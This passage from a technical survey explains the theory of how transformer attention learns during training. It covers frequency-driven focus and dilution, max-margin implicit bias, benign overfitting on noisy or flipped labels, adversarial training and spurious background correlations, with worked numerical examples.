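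Chen and colleagues then trained the same one-layer model on WikiText and on TinyStories, a set of simple synthetic stories. They tracked the three most frequent tokens and three random tokens of medium frequency. In a WikiText example, the attention of the query "continue" started out diluted, focused on the whitespace token, became diluted again and then settled on "continue" itself. The theory's first cycle doesn't include the initial dilution, though it could belong to an earlier cycle. The results on TinyStories were similar.

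The whitespace token's embedding kept growing, while the embeddings of other tracked tokens shrank for a time. Even the most frequent tokens' embeddings sometimes shrank, which the researchers attribute to variation between batches in a single pass through the data. These observations cover a handful of tokens in a model with one head and no layer normalisation, so they show that the cycle can occur on real text but not how common it is.

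### Simple statistics first

*Context Staircase* (Yao, Hang and Xu, 2026) explains more generally why simple statistics have influence early in training. Under small initialization, a token's embedding first reflects which labels occur with that token, and later which labels occur with it together with one or more context tokens. Each additional context token multiplies its contribution to the gradient by another embedding. With embeddings of size 0.01, each factor makes the contribution about a hundred times smaller, until the embeddings grow. In an addition task, the numbers' embeddings first formed a smooth ordered line and later separated into odd and even.

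*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) measured when a model learned each token and found that it learned frequent tokens first and rare ones substantially later. For transformers that recommend products or videos, *LLM Biases* (Han, Hu and Zhang, 2026) derived a related distortion, in which small differences in popularity between items can become disproportionately large differences in how often users see them. Neither result shows that attention goes through cycles of focus and dilution.

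Frequency also helps when the frequent token is the relevant one. *The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) studies inputs of $T$ tokens of dimension $d$ in which only the last token determines the answer. Uniform attention gives that token a weight of $1/T$, and the loss barely falls for a period that grows roughly as $T\sqrt{d}$. If the relevant token occurs $B$ times in the input, this period is $B$ times shorter.

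Repetition across examples works differently. Suppose the relevant token is the same special vector in a fraction $p$ of the examples. The output weights learn that vector's direction early, and attention then moves to the relevant position, which helps the model learn the other directions. The delay shrinks by a factor of about $\sqrt{p^2 d + (1-p)^2}$, so with $d = 64$ and $p = 0.2$ it is 44% shorter, even on test examples without the special vector. The advantage is temporary because learning is slower in the long run, and more realistic models can overfit to the repeated data. In a two-layer transformer trained with Adam, repetition within the input also helped, but the delay fell only as $B^{-0.80}$.

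### Learning one attention pattern after another

Even if all tokens are equally frequent, attention can learn in stages. Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, used sequences in which the next token depends on 12 earlier positions, divided into three groups of four. Each group influences the next token through its own matrix, and the matrices differ in size. A single-layer transformer with three heads can solve the task by assigning one head to each group.

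All three heads first attended to the most influential group. One of them then moved to the second group, and finally each head attended to a different group. The model's predictions approached those of a predictor that uses only the first group, then two groups, then all three. The heads learned the groups in order of influence rather than distance, since the same transition occurred when the researchers reversed the order of the groups.

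A simplified regression version explains why attention initially grows faster at positions with more influence. The influence of position $k$ is measured by $m_k$, the size of its matrix. Under uniform attention, the value matrix learns the position's contribution at a rate proportional to $m_k$. The attention gradient for that position is proportional to $m_k$ times what the value matrix has learned, so attention initially grows in proportion to $m_k^2$. A position with 1.5 times the influence of another gets an attention gradient 2.25 times as large.

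Heads that start out identical get identical gradients and never separate. Yüksel and colleagues proved that $h$ such heads all converge on the most influential position, each supplying $1/h$ of its contribution. If the heads initially differ by a small amount $\varepsilon$, they stay close together for a time of order $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ before they can diverge. A head that breaks away learns the next position, under further conditions on its starting weights and in an approximation where the other heads adjust quickly. While that head still attends partly to the first position, the other heads cancel the unwanted part of its output.

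The experiments support both points. With exactly equal starting attention, the model learned only one pattern. When all the groups were equally influential, it learned one pattern by chance and then the other two at the same time. Smaller training sets also reduced the number of stages. With 600 samples, the model put most of its attention on the first two groups and almost none on the third.

### Where the accounts disagree

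In the theorem of Li and colleagues, the total attention on label-relevant tokens rises steadily towards 1. *Scan and Snap*, by Tian and colleagues, is compatible with this rise in the total, since common tokens lose attention to distinct ones, but the two results differ in how attention is divided among the relevant tokens. Li and colleagues' relevant tokens are copies of a single pattern, so they share the attention roughly equally. In *Scan and Snap*, the distinct tokens have different frequencies and compete for attention, which may concentrate on only one or two out of ten.

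The difference in data also explains the later rise in *JoMA*. Li and colleagues' network has nonlinear neurons too, but each of their examples contains only one pattern that supports its label, so there is no weaker relevant token to catch up. Their data also can't produce the successive stages that Yüksel and colleagues describe, which need several relevant patterns of unequal influence.

*Focus and Dilution* is harder to reconcile with steady concentration, because attention on the relevant token can fall before it rises, as it does from 10% to 4% in the example. This is partly because the most frequent input token is also the most frequent label. In Chen and Luo's binary classifier, the weights condense towards the sum of all tokens in the positive examples minus the sum of all tokens in the negative ones, so a token that is equally common in both cancels, however frequent it is. In the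 Markov task, tokens would cancel this way only if they all had the same frequency, which would make $\pi_i - 1/d$ zero and remove the frequency-driven gradient.

Initialization also matters. Li and colleagues' initial model already separates the patterns, whereas Chen and colleagues' model starts with almost no signal in any direction. The direction that grows fastest therefore dominates before their model can distinguish the rare tokens.

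Trained embeddings then link the queries, so learning from a frequent query can change the attention of a rare one. This cannot happen in *Scan and Snap*, where every query has its own row of attention scores. The value of −0.42 for the rare queries in the Markov example implies that, with separate scores, their attention to the frequent token would fall as soon as attention began to learn. Training the same model with fixed, perpendicular embeddings would test this explanation. If it is correct, the early focus on the most frequent token should disappear for rare queries but remain when that token is itself the query.

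## Which tokens attention selects after long training

A training set rarely determines the attention weights uniquely. If one setting of the weights gives the useful token the highest attention score in every example, so do many nearby settings and all larger multiples of them. Gradient descent still tends to reach particular solutions among those that fit the data, a tendency theorists call its implicit bias.

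The idea is modeled on linear classifiers. If a straight line can separate the positive training points from the negative ones, infinitely many lines usually can. The max-margin classifier is the separating line whose distance to the nearest point is largest, and a support vector machine (SVM) computes it. Soudry and co-authors proved in 2018 that when gradient descent minimizes the logistic loss, $\ln(1+e^{-yf})$, on such data, the weights grow without limit but their direction converges to that of the max-margin classifier.

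### The smallest weights that separate one token

Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism*, carried this idea over to attention, with tokens in place of data points. Their model has one trainable query vector $p$, such as the query of a classification token, and at first the output weights stay fixed. Let $k_{it}$ be the key of token $t$ in example $i$, and choose one token $\alpha_i$ in each example. The token-selection problem is to find the shortest $p$ with

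$$p^\top (k_{i\alpha_i} - k_{it}) \ge 1 \quad \text{for every other token } t \text{ in every example } i.$$

Suppose there is one example, in which the chosen token has the key $(1, 0)$ and the other two tokens have the keys $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 2)$. For the chosen token to score at least 1 higher than each of the others, $p$ must satisfy $p_1 \ge 1$ and $-2p_2 \ge 1$. The shortest such vector is $p = (1, -0.5)$, which gives the chosen token a score of 1 and the others a score of 0. The chosen token then gets only 58% of the attention, but multiplying $p$ by 5 raises its share to 98.7%.

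This direction wins because softmax is exponential in the scores. A rival whose score is $g$ lower than the chosen token's gets $e^{-g}$ times as much attention, so as $p$ gets longer, the rival with the smallest gap comes to hold nearly all the remaining attention. For example, $5 \times (1, -0.5)$ leaves 1.3% of the attention on the rivals, while a vector of the same length in the direction $(1, -1)$ leaves 1.9%. Doubling the length of both vectors reduces these shares to 0.009% and 0.037%.

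Because this argument relies on softmax, the theory of Tarzanagh and colleagues covers any smooth loss that keeps falling as the output moves further towards the correct label. It does not cover the hinge and squared losses, which most of the pattern-based theorems use.

### Optimal and locally optimal tokens

With fixed output weights $v$, a token $x_{it}$ contributes $y_i v^\top x_{it}$ towards the correct label. (Tarzanagh and colleagues call this the token's score, which is unrelated to its attention score.) The optimal token in an example is the one that contributes most. Attention outputs a weighted average of the tokens, and the average contribution cannot exceed the largest one, so the loss is lowest when the optimal token gets all the attention.

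Tarzanagh and colleagues first consider the regularisation path, which consists of the best $p$ of each length. If every example has a single optimal token and $p$ can separate these tokens from the rest, the direction of the path converges to the max-margin solution for them. Gradient descent is not guaranteed to converge to this solution, because it follows the local slope and can miss a better solution elsewhere.

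Three tokens on a line are enough to show this. Their keys are 1, 0 and −1, and their contributions are 1, 0 and 2, so the third is optimal. The query is a single number $p$, and the output is

$$f = \frac{e^{p} + 2e^{-p}}{e^{p} + 1 + e^{-p}}.$$

For $p$ above about 1.0, the output rises as $p$ increases. Gradient descent that starts at $p = 2$, where the optimal token has 1.6% of the attention, therefore keeps moving away from that token, and the output approaches 1 instead of 2. To reach the optimal token, attention would first have to shift towards the useless middle token, which would raise the loss. Gradient descent that starts anywhere below 1.0 reaches the optimal token.

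In general, a chosen token's neighbours are the other tokens whose gap to it in the token-selection problem is exactly 1. A choice of tokens is locally optimal if each chosen token contributes more than its neighbours. In the example, the token at 1 has only the token at 0 as a neighbour, because its gap to the optimal token is 2. Tarzanagh and colleagues proved that gradient descent converges to a locally optimal direction if the initial weights have a large enough norm and point close enough to that direction. They proved convergence to the optimal token from any start only for a single training example in which all other tokens contribute equally.

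In the follow-up, *Transformers as Support Vector Machines*, Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues (2023) trained attention on random data with five examples of five tokens each, 500 times for each dimension. The share of runs that selected the optimal tokens approached 100% as the dimension grew. Their explanation is that in high dimensions, nearly every unselected token is a neighbour of the selected one. An inferior choice then usually has the optimal token among its neighbours, so it is not locally optimal. It remains a conjecture that gradient descent must succeed under these conditions.

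### Training keys and queries separately

In self-attention the query changes between examples, so the follow-up replaces $p$ with a matrix $W$ that gives token $x$ the score $x^\top W z$ for query $z$. Gradient descent can train $W$ directly or, as in real transformers, as a product of a key matrix and a query matrix. Both versions can represent the same scores, but training minimises a different measure of the size of $W$ in each.

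If $W$ is trained directly, the relevant size is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If separate key and query matrices are trained, it is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values, which are the factors by which $W$ stretches its principal directions. When a singular value $s$ is written as a product $kq$, the choice $k = q = \sqrt{s}$ minimizes $(k^2 + q^2)/2$, and the minimum is $s$. Each direction therefore adds $s$ to the total, instead of the $s^2$ it adds to the squared Frobenius norm, which favours solutions that use few directions.

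Let rows stand for directions in which tokens differ and columns for queries. Suppose the training set requires three of the four entries of $W$ to be at least 1 and leaves the lower left one free. The two solutions are

$$W_{\text{direct}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{\text{separate}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first matrix has the smaller sum of squares (3 versus 4), while the second has rank one and the smaller nuclear norm (2 versus 2.24). They rank the training tokens equally well, but they differ on the combination absent from training. The first matrix produces no preference there, while the second applies the preference learned for the second query to the first query as well.

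*Transformers as Support Vector Machines* proves the distinction for regularisation paths but finds it for gradient descent only in experiments. Sheen, Chen and colleagues (2024) proved in *Implicit Regularization of Gradient Flow on One-Layer Softmax Attention* that gradient flow with separate matrices minimises the nuclear norm when it reaches the lowest possible loss. Their proof requires separable data. It also requires starting weights that align with the data, unless the two matrices are diagonal.

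### How fast attention gets there

The results so far describe the limit of training but not how fast training approaches it. *Implicit Bias and Fast Convergence Rates for Self-attention* (Vasudeva, Deora and Thrampoulidis, 2024) gave the first rates, using normalised gradient descent, which divides each gradient by its length so that every step is equally long. With fixed output weights and small starting weights, the direction of $W$ converges to the max-margin solution from any starting direction. Its error falls as $t^{-3/4}$, so halving the error takes about 2.5 times as many steps.

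With normalised gradient descent, attention on tokens other than the optimal one falls exponentially in the number of steps. With ordinary gradient descent, it falls only as $1/t$ in the simplified calculation for the majority-vote model, because the gradient shrinks as that attention does. If the score gap between the optimal token and the others initially grows by 0.01 per step in both cases, it reaches 10 after 1,000 normalised steps but only 2.4 after 1,000 ordinary ones. After 10,000 steps, the gaps are 100 and 4.6. Vasudeva and colleagues proved that ordinary gradient descent also converges from any starting direction under the same conditions, but they gave no rate.

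These conditions rule out the trap with three tokens on a line. All non-optimal tokens in an example must contribute equally, so none stands out as second best. Tokens from different examples must also be nearly perpendicular, unless they are optimal tokens with the same label.

Over shorter training, the loss function also affects which examples attention learns first. When the optimal tokens already hold most of the attention, an example's gradient is proportional to its optimal token's contribution $c$ times the slope of the loss. With the linear loss $-yf$, the slope is constant, so an example with $c = 4$ has four times the gradient of one with $c = 1$. With the logistic loss, the example with $c = 1$ has 3.7 times the gradient of the one with $c = 4$.

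The choice of optimiser may change which solution training approaches. *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data* (2025) identifies these solutions for Adam and related methods, but only for linear models, and lists self-attention as future work. There is some evidence from a realistic network that attention concentrates as the weights grow. Tarzanagh and colleagues trained a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 for 400 epochs, and the classification token's attention became sparser while the last layer's key-query weights grew. They did not measure whether the direction of those weights approached a max-margin solution.

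### When the output weights train too

When the output weights train along with attention, each token's contribution keeps changing, so "the token that contributes most" has no fixed meaning. Tarzanagh and colleagues therefore define optimal tokens by the label margin. For each way of selecting one token per example, they find the linear classifier that best separates the selected tokens by label and measure its margin. The optimal tokens are the selection with the largest margin, provided that mixing in any other token would reduce it.

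Suppose every positive image contains a bird patch and a leaf patch, and every negative image contains a fish patch and a water patch. The four patterns are perpendicular. The animal patterns have length 1 and the background patterns have length 2. Selecting either the animal patches or the background patches classifies every training image correctly. Selecting the animals gives a label margin of 0.71 and selecting the backgrounds gives 1.41, so the background patches are optimal, but only because their vectors are longer.

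For joint training, Tarzanagh and colleagues proved convergence to the optimal tokens only along the regularisation path. Vasudeva and colleagues proved it for gradient descent in a narrower setting, where each example has two random token vectors and the longer one determines the label. The error in the direction of $W$ falls roughly as $1/\ln t$, down to a tolerance set in advance, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps, such as from 1,000 to a million. The rate is slow partly because the proof uses shrinking steps for attention. The training loss falls much faster, so a model can classify the training set almost perfectly long before its attention weights are close to their final direction. For the output weights, the theorem guarantees only a quarter of the maximum margin.

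Joint training can also single out a token when no token is better than another. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (Varre, Rofin and Flammarion, 2026) studies a model that trains one list of attention scores and a separate value vector for each token. Any mixture of tokens could fit the target. The token whose value starts out largest in the direction of the target gains attention, which makes its value grow faster and further increases its attention. With the logistic loss and equal starting scores, that token ends up with all the attention, so the random initial values determine which token is selected.

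With the squared loss, attention in this model concentrates only partly, because the error disappears first. That is not true of the squared loss in general. Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026), in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, studied a task in which the model must find the one earlier token that correlates with the query and copy its successor. Under conditions they identify, no finite weights minimise the loss, and any run that brings the training loss to zero and meets some further technical conditions converges to a max-margin direction. The weights grow only as the logarithm of training time, so going from 1,000 to a million steps roughly doubles their length.

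Varre and colleagues also trained one-layer classifiers on sequences in which every token alone reveals the label. Uniform attention would solve this task, but the softmax models relied on so few tokens that changing a single one could often reverse the prediction. This sensitivity was weaker in models with more heads and layers, whose heads attended to different tokens.

### Embeddings that learn from label counts

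In the analyses above, the token vectors are given. Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens*, let training produce them, which makes it possible to predict from the data which words attention will select. The key quantity is a word's signed frequency,

$$\alpha_s = \frac{(\text{occurrences of } s \text{ in positive texts}) - (\text{occurrences in negative texts})}{\text{number of tokens in the training set}}.$$

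The embeddings start random and the output vector $v$ is fixed. One gradient step of size $\eta_0$ adds about $\tfrac{1}{2}\eta_0\alpha_s v$ to the embedding of word $s$. The word's contribution to the output is then proportional to how much more often it occurs with one label than with the other.

Wu and colleagues then freeze the embeddings and train only the classification token's vector $p$. They assume that each text contains exactly one word that occurs with only one label in the training set, and that the signed frequency of every other word is zero. Under these assumptions, $p$ grows without bound. If its direction converges, the limiting direction selects all the one-label words and is the max-margin solution for that selection. Unlike the local theorem of Tarzanagh and colleagues, this result does not require $p$ to start near the solution.

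Attention may also give the same top score to some, but not all, zero-frequency words. Wu and colleagues exclude such ties when the selection without them has a clearly larger margin than any other. The theorem requires far more dimensions than is practical, about $10^{89}$ for ten texts of ten words.

In more realistic experiments, Wu and colleagues trained all the parameters of one- and two-layer models on IMDB film reviews and Yelp business reviews. Words that were distributed more unevenly between positive and negative reviews contributed more to the output and had higher attention scores. The two-layer model includes a skip connection and layer normalisation, so the pattern isn't limited to the simplest architecture.

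### When attention cannot or should not pick one token

Max-margin selection requires weights that rank the chosen token first in every example, and such weights may not exist. In the majority-vote data, for instance, a single fixed query cannot rank $\mu_1$ first in positive examples and $\mu_2$ first in negative ones. Tarzanagh and colleagues do not resolve the case where no such weights exist.

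In high dimensions, the problem is instead that attention can separate too many choices of tokens. *Transformers as Support Vector Machines* proves that attention can separate any choice of tokens in almost every dataset if the dimension is at least as large as both the number of training examples and one less than the number of tokens per example. With 1,000 images of 49 patches, 1,000 dimensions are enough to select an arbitrary patch in each image. Separability is therefore no evidence that the selected patches are relevant, and the same freedom can let attention fit noisy labels.

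A nonlinear layer after attention can also make a mixture of tokens better than any single one. Suppose three perpendicular tokens of length 1 contribute 1, 0.9 and 0, and the output layer subtracts half the squared length of the mixture. The output is highest when attention gives the first two tokens 55% and 45% and the third nothing. *Transformers as Support Vector Machines* proposes that in such cases the weights split into two parts. One part grows without limit and separates the selected tokens from the rest by a max-margin rule, while the other stays finite and sets the proportions among the selected tokens. In experiments with a ReLU output layer, this description matched the trained weights with an average correlation above 0.99 in higher dimensions. The comparison left out runs in which some tokens had attention weights between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-3}$.

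### A selected token need not determine the label

All these definitions of an optimal token refer to the training labels and the token vectors, not to how the labels came about. A token can therefore be optimal because it separates the training examples, even though it has no bearing on the label. Four short reviews show how this can happen under the assumptions of Wu and colleagues:

| Review | Label |
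|---|---|
| good film Paris | positive |
| not bad Paris | positive |
| bad film Rome | negative |
| not good Rome | negative |

The opinion determines the label, but "good", "bad", "not" and "film" each occur once with each label, so their signed frequencies are zero. "Paris" occurs only in positive reviews and "Rome" only in negative ones. If the theorem's other conditions hold, attention therefore selects "Paris" and "Rome". If it selects nothing else, the model attends to "Rome" in the new review "good film Rome" and predicts a negative label.

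Such words also arise by chance. A word that is equally likely in both classes and occurs in five reviews has a 1 in 32 chance that all five are positive. Among 10,000 such words, about 310 would occur only in positive reviews and about 310 only in negative ones. In their experiments on real reviews, Wu and colleagues removed every word that occurred fewer than 50 times, which makes such coincidences extremely unlikely. This filter would not remove a frequent word like "Paris" that appears with only one label throughout the training set for some other reason.

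## When training learns noise or a spurious pattern

Gradient descent changes the weights to lower the training loss, and several kinds of patch in a photograph labelled "bird" can help with that. Patches of the bird contain the pattern that determines the label. Patches of foliage may contain a spurious pattern, which accompanies the label in the training data without determining it. A scratch that appears in no other photograph is noise, but the model can use it to memorise that one example. On new photographs, the foliage pattern helps only if the backgrounds are the same, and the scratch doesn't help at all.

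### Signal tokens and noise tokens

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveil Benign Overfitting for Transformer in Vision*, analysed the competition between the label-determining pattern and the noise. Each of their examples has $M$ tokens. One is the signal token, which equals $\mu_+$ in positive examples and $\mu_-$ in negative ones. These two vectors are perpendicular and have the same length, $\|\mu\|$. The other tokens are random noise, drawn afresh for every example. With a standard deviation of $\sigma_p$ in each of $d$ dimensions, a noise token has a length of about $\sigma_p\sqrt{d}$, so the signal-to-noise ratio is

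$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\|\mu\|}{\sigma_p\sqrt{d}}.$$

One noise token in each example has a standard deviation $5\sqrt{M}$ times as large. The model has one attention layer followed by a fixed linear layer. The query, key and value matrices are all trained from small random weights.

In high dimensions, noise tokens from different examples are nearly perpendicular, so the model can always fit the training set by memorising noise. Theorists call overfitting benign if the model still predicts well on new data, and harmful if it doesn't. Jiang and colleagues proved that the outcome depends on $N \cdot \mathrm{SNR}^2$, where $N$ is the number of training examples. The test loss is close to zero when this quantity is above some constant and stays high when it is below some constant, although the training loss falls equally low in both cases.

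The product $N \cdot \mathrm{SNR}^2$ comes from the first updates to the value matrix, when attention is still nearly uniform. Every positive example changes the contribution of $\mu_+$ in the same direction, by an amount proportional to $\|\mu\|^2$. A noise token's contribution changes only through its own example, by an amount proportional to the token's squared length. The signal therefore receives about $N/2$ such changes and each noise token receives one, so the ratio of the signal's total change to that of an ordinary noise token is $N \cdot \mathrm{SNR}^2/2$.

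### One case on each side of the boundary

Jiang and colleagues tracked training in one benign and one harmful case, both with 4 tokens in 2,048 dimensions. In both cases, the strong noise token has a length of about 45, which is longer than the signal. The last three rows follow from their settings.

| | Benign case | Harmful case |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 16 | 10 |
| Signal length | 25 | 15 |
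| $N \cdot \mathrm{SNR}^2$ | 1,953 | 440 |
| Combined push on one signal | 5,000 | 1,125 |
| Push on one strong noise token | 2,048 | 2,048 |

In the benign case, the signal's contribution grew faster than the strong noise token's, so the score gradient favoured the signal and attention moved towards it. In the harmful case, the noise token's contribution grew faster, and attention moved towards the noise. Both shifts reinforce themselves because the value matrix learns faster about tokens that get more attention.

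The proof for the benign side has three stages. In the first, the value matrix learns until the signal contributes at least $3M$ times as much as any noise token, a ratio that small random initial weights do not guarantee. In the second, the signal's contribution grows linearly with time and attention concentrates on the signal. In the third, the signal has nearly all the attention and the error shrinks, so the signal's contribution grows only logarithmically.

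This concentration of attention does not fully carry over to new examples. The score between a new noise token's query and the signal is zero on average, so the noise tokens of a new image may not attend to its signal. The model still predicts well because its value matrix has learned the signals and hardly responds to new noise.

Jiang and colleagues trained models on 2 to 20 examples of 16 tokens each, at many signal strengths, to find the boundary between low and high test loss. It lay near the curve $N \cdot \mathrm{SNR}^2 = 1000$. This threshold is large because the SNR excludes the strong noise token, whose variance here is 400 times that of the others. If the SNR is computed with the strong token's variance instead, the boundary is at 2.5, close to the value of 2 at which the pushes on signal and noise balance.

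The proof predicts how the boundary scales but not where it lies. Its time bound for the first stage makes sense only if $N \cdot \mathrm{SNR}^2$ exceeds about 6 million in this setting. The test loss of a two-layer transformer trained on handwritten digits with noisy borders also went from high to low as $N$ and the SNR rose.

### Fitting wrong labels in two steps

All the labels in that model are correct, so the signal alone is enough to fit the training set. In *Benign Overfitting in Single-Head Attention*, Magen, Shang and colleagues (2024) flip each training label with a small probability, because they consider wrong labels essential for testing whether a perfect fit conflicts with good predictions. The signal in a flipped example still points to the true label, so the model can fit the wrong label only through noise.

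In one model, attention and the output each have a single trainable vector, and both vectors start at zero. Two gradient steps of the right size can provably fit every training label, including the flipped ones, while the error on correctly labelled new examples is close to zero.

The settings of one of their experiments show what each step does. The experiment used 200 examples, each with two 40,000-dimensional tokens, a signal of length 30, 5% flipped labels and a step size of 0.025. The numbers below ignore the small overlaps between noise tokens. Positive values favour the label given in the data.

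| Example | Signal's contribution | Noise token's contribution | Attention on noise | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label, after step 1 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 50% | 1.9 |
| Flipped label, after step 1 | −2.5 | 1.3 | 50% | −0.6 |
| Correct label, after step 2 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 42% | 2.4 |
| Flipped label, after step 2 | −3.0 | 2.9 | 95% | 2.6 |
| New example, after step 2 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 47% | 1.6 |

In the first step, only the output vector changes. It learns the signals and, more weakly, every noise token. The model then fits the correctly labelled examples but not the ones with flipped labels, so its training accuracy is 95%.

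In the second step, each flipped example has about five times the gradient of a correctly labelled one, because its loss is larger. The output vector therefore learns the noise tokens of the flipped examples much faster. In those examples only the noise token supports the given label, so attention moves to it. In the other examples the signal contributes more than the noise, and attention moves slightly towards the signal.

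The theorem needs many dimensions so that the noise in a new example is nearly perpendicular to everything the model has memorised. The memorised noise then hardly affects the prediction. With a smaller step size, the model went through the same sequence in about 150 steps. The two-step run worked at $n \cdot \mathrm{SNR}^2 = 4.5$, where $n$ is the number of examples, although the theorem requires at least 36 for two tokens.

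### Why the signal must be strong enough

Magen and colleagues proved that a signal-to-noise ratio of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ is sufficient for gradient descent to overfit benignly. They proved that a ratio of this order is also necessary for a different learning rule, the max-margin solution for weights of limited length.

A rough calculation with two tokens per example shows where the threshold comes from. Suppose attention can select either token in each example. An output vector that fits the correctly labelled examples through the two signals, each of length $\rho$, has a squared length of $2/\rho^2$. Fitting them through their noise tokens adds $1/d$ per example instead, or $(1-\eta)n/d$ in total if a fraction $\eta$ of the labels are flipped. The flipped examples need their noise tokens in both cases. The signals therefore give the shorter vector if

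$$n \cdot \mathrm{SNR}^2 > \frac{2}{1-\eta},$$

which is about 2.2 when 10% of the labels are flipped. With a weaker signal, memorising every example takes less weight than learning the rule.

According to the theorem, when $n \cdot \mathrm{SNR}^2$ is below an unspecified constant, the max-margin solution misclassifies at least one in sixteen new examples, even when their labels are correct. Nobody has proved this for two steps of gradient descent. In Magen and colleagues' gradient descent experiments, which used five tokens and 10% flipped labels, the boundary was close to $n \cdot \mathrm{SNR}^2 = 2.1$.

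### When only attention trains

Attention can also memorise wrong labels by itself. Sakamoto and Sato (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Token Selection of Attention Mechanism*, fixed an output vector that already reads the signals correctly and trained only the attention weights. Their examples also contain a confusion token, which carries a weak copy of the opposite class's signal. They trained on 20 examples with 20% flipped labels:

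| Signal length | Dimensions | $n \cdot \mathrm{SNR}^2$ | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 200 | 80% | 100% |
| 20 | 2,000 | 4 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 5,000 | 0.1 | 100% | 87% |

With the strongest signal, attention selected the signal token even in examples with flipped labels, and the model did not fit those labels. With the medium signal, attention selected the confusion token in the flipped examples and the signal token in the rest. With the weakest signal, it sometimes selected irrelevant tokens whose noise happened to fit the wrong label.

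In their theorem, benign overfitting occurs on the side of the boundary where $n \cdot \mathrm{SNR}^2$ is small, whereas Jiang and colleagues found overfitting harmful there. The fixed output vector explains much of the difference. It already maps the signals to the correct labels, so a model whose attention has memorised some noise can still predict well, and overfitting becomes harmful only at a much lower SNR.

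However, a model can start to predict well long after it fits the training data perfectly. The training time needed for good predictions includes the factor $e^{1/(n \cdot \mathrm{SNR}^2)}$, which, ignoring constants, is about 150 when $n \cdot \mathrm{SNR}^2$ is 0.2 and about 22,000 when it is 0.1.

Sakamoto and Sato then trained the last attention layer of pretrained models on data with 10% wrong labels. The language model BERT, classifying news topics, fitted the training set almost perfectly, but its test accuracy fell from 83.6% with 20 training examples to 77.6% with 1,000. A vision transformer that classified handwritten digits improved from 88.5% to 91.4% over the same range. The SNR of real data is unknown, so these results illustrate the regimes but don't test where the boundaries between them lie.

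### Training against an adversary

*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) extends the model of Jiang and colleagues to adversarial training. Before each weight update, an adversary moves every token by up to a distance $\tau$ in the direction that raises the loss most, and the model trains on the altered tokens.

If $\tau$ is at most of order $\|\mu\|/\log d_h$, where $\|\mu\|$ is the signal length and $d_h$ is the dimension of the key vectors, training proceeds much as it does without an adversary. The condition for benign overfitting is still that $N \cdot \mathrm{SNR}^2$ exceeds a constant.

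When $\tau$ is larger but still below the signal length, the perturbations cancel the difference between the updates for signal and noise tokens. Attention then stays close to uniform throughout training, and the transformer behaves like a linear model. It can still overfit benignly, but doing so takes about $M$ times as long, and reaching a training loss of $\varepsilon$ requires $N \cdot \mathrm{SNR}^2$ to be at least of order $1/\varepsilon$.

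If $\tau$ is at least the signal length, the adversary can erase the signal token. Zhang and colleagues proved that every classifier then has an error of at least 25% on altered test data. Failure must begin at a smaller $\tau$, because the midpoint between $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ is $0.71\|\mu\|$ from each, and an adversary with a $\tau$ of that size can make the two classes look identical.

Their main experiments used a perturbation of 5% of the signal length, well within the range where attention still learns. On synthetic data, a boundary of the form $N \cdot \mathrm{SNR}^2 = \text{constant}$ again separated high from low accuracy. The theory assumes correct labels, as does that of Jiang and colleagues.

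### A perfect companion of the label

More training examples reduce the relative influence of noise because noise varies between examples, but they do not reduce the relative influence of a pattern that appears with the label in every example.

Suppose each bird photograph contains one bird patch and one leaf patch, and neither pattern occurs in any other photograph. If the two patterns are perpendicular, equally long and start with equal weights, every example gives their output weights the same gradient, so their contributions $v_j$ stay equal. With four tokens, uniform attention and contributions of 0.4, 0.4, 0 and 0, the output is 0.2. If the target is 1 and the loss is squared, one gradient step raises the attention scores of the bird and the leaf by $0.04\,\eta$ each.

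The gradient depends on the error, the attention weights and the contributions, and none of these contains information about which pattern caused the label. If leaves determined the label instead, and birds only accompanied the leaves, training would proceed the same way.

If a spurious pattern covers more of the image than the label-determining pattern it appears with, the model can even learn to attend to the spurious one instead. In the photograph with 6 bird patches and 43 leaf patches, uniform attention makes the leaf's output weight grow about seven times as fast as the bird's. Once each leaf patch contributes 0.7 and each bird patch 0.1, the average contribution is 0.63. The bird patches are below that average, so their attention scores fall, and attention shifts from the bird, which determines the label, to the leaves.

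*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) defines core features as those that have the same distribution for a given label in the training and test data, and spurious features as those that do not. Gradient descent never uses the test data, so it can't distinguish the two by this definition. If a type of bird is correlated with a background in the training data, for example, training needs examples that break the correlation, or an initial model that already treats the bird and background differently, to separate them.

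### Birds and airplanes on plant backgrounds

Li and colleagues created a strong but imperfect correlation by placing 90% of the birds in their training set, but only 10% of the airplanes, on plant backgrounds. The other images had blank backgrounds. In the test set, half of the images in each class had plant backgrounds. A model that classified images only by whether they contained plants would score 90% on a balanced training set and 50% on the test set.

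The training set had 10,000 images and the test set had 2,000. Training started from one of two models, both pretrained without images of birds or airplanes. With both models, test accuracy rose as more of the background tokens were removed. The model pretrained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 did better than the one pretrained on eight classes with 500 images each.

Removing background weakens the correlation with plants and also raises the fraction of label-relevant tokens. In the ten-class version of the experiment, accuracy rose with that fraction even when the backgrounds were random. A control with plants behind half of each class in training would separate the two effects. The sample-complexity theorem can't separate them because it assumes that irrelevant patterns are uncorrelated with the label.

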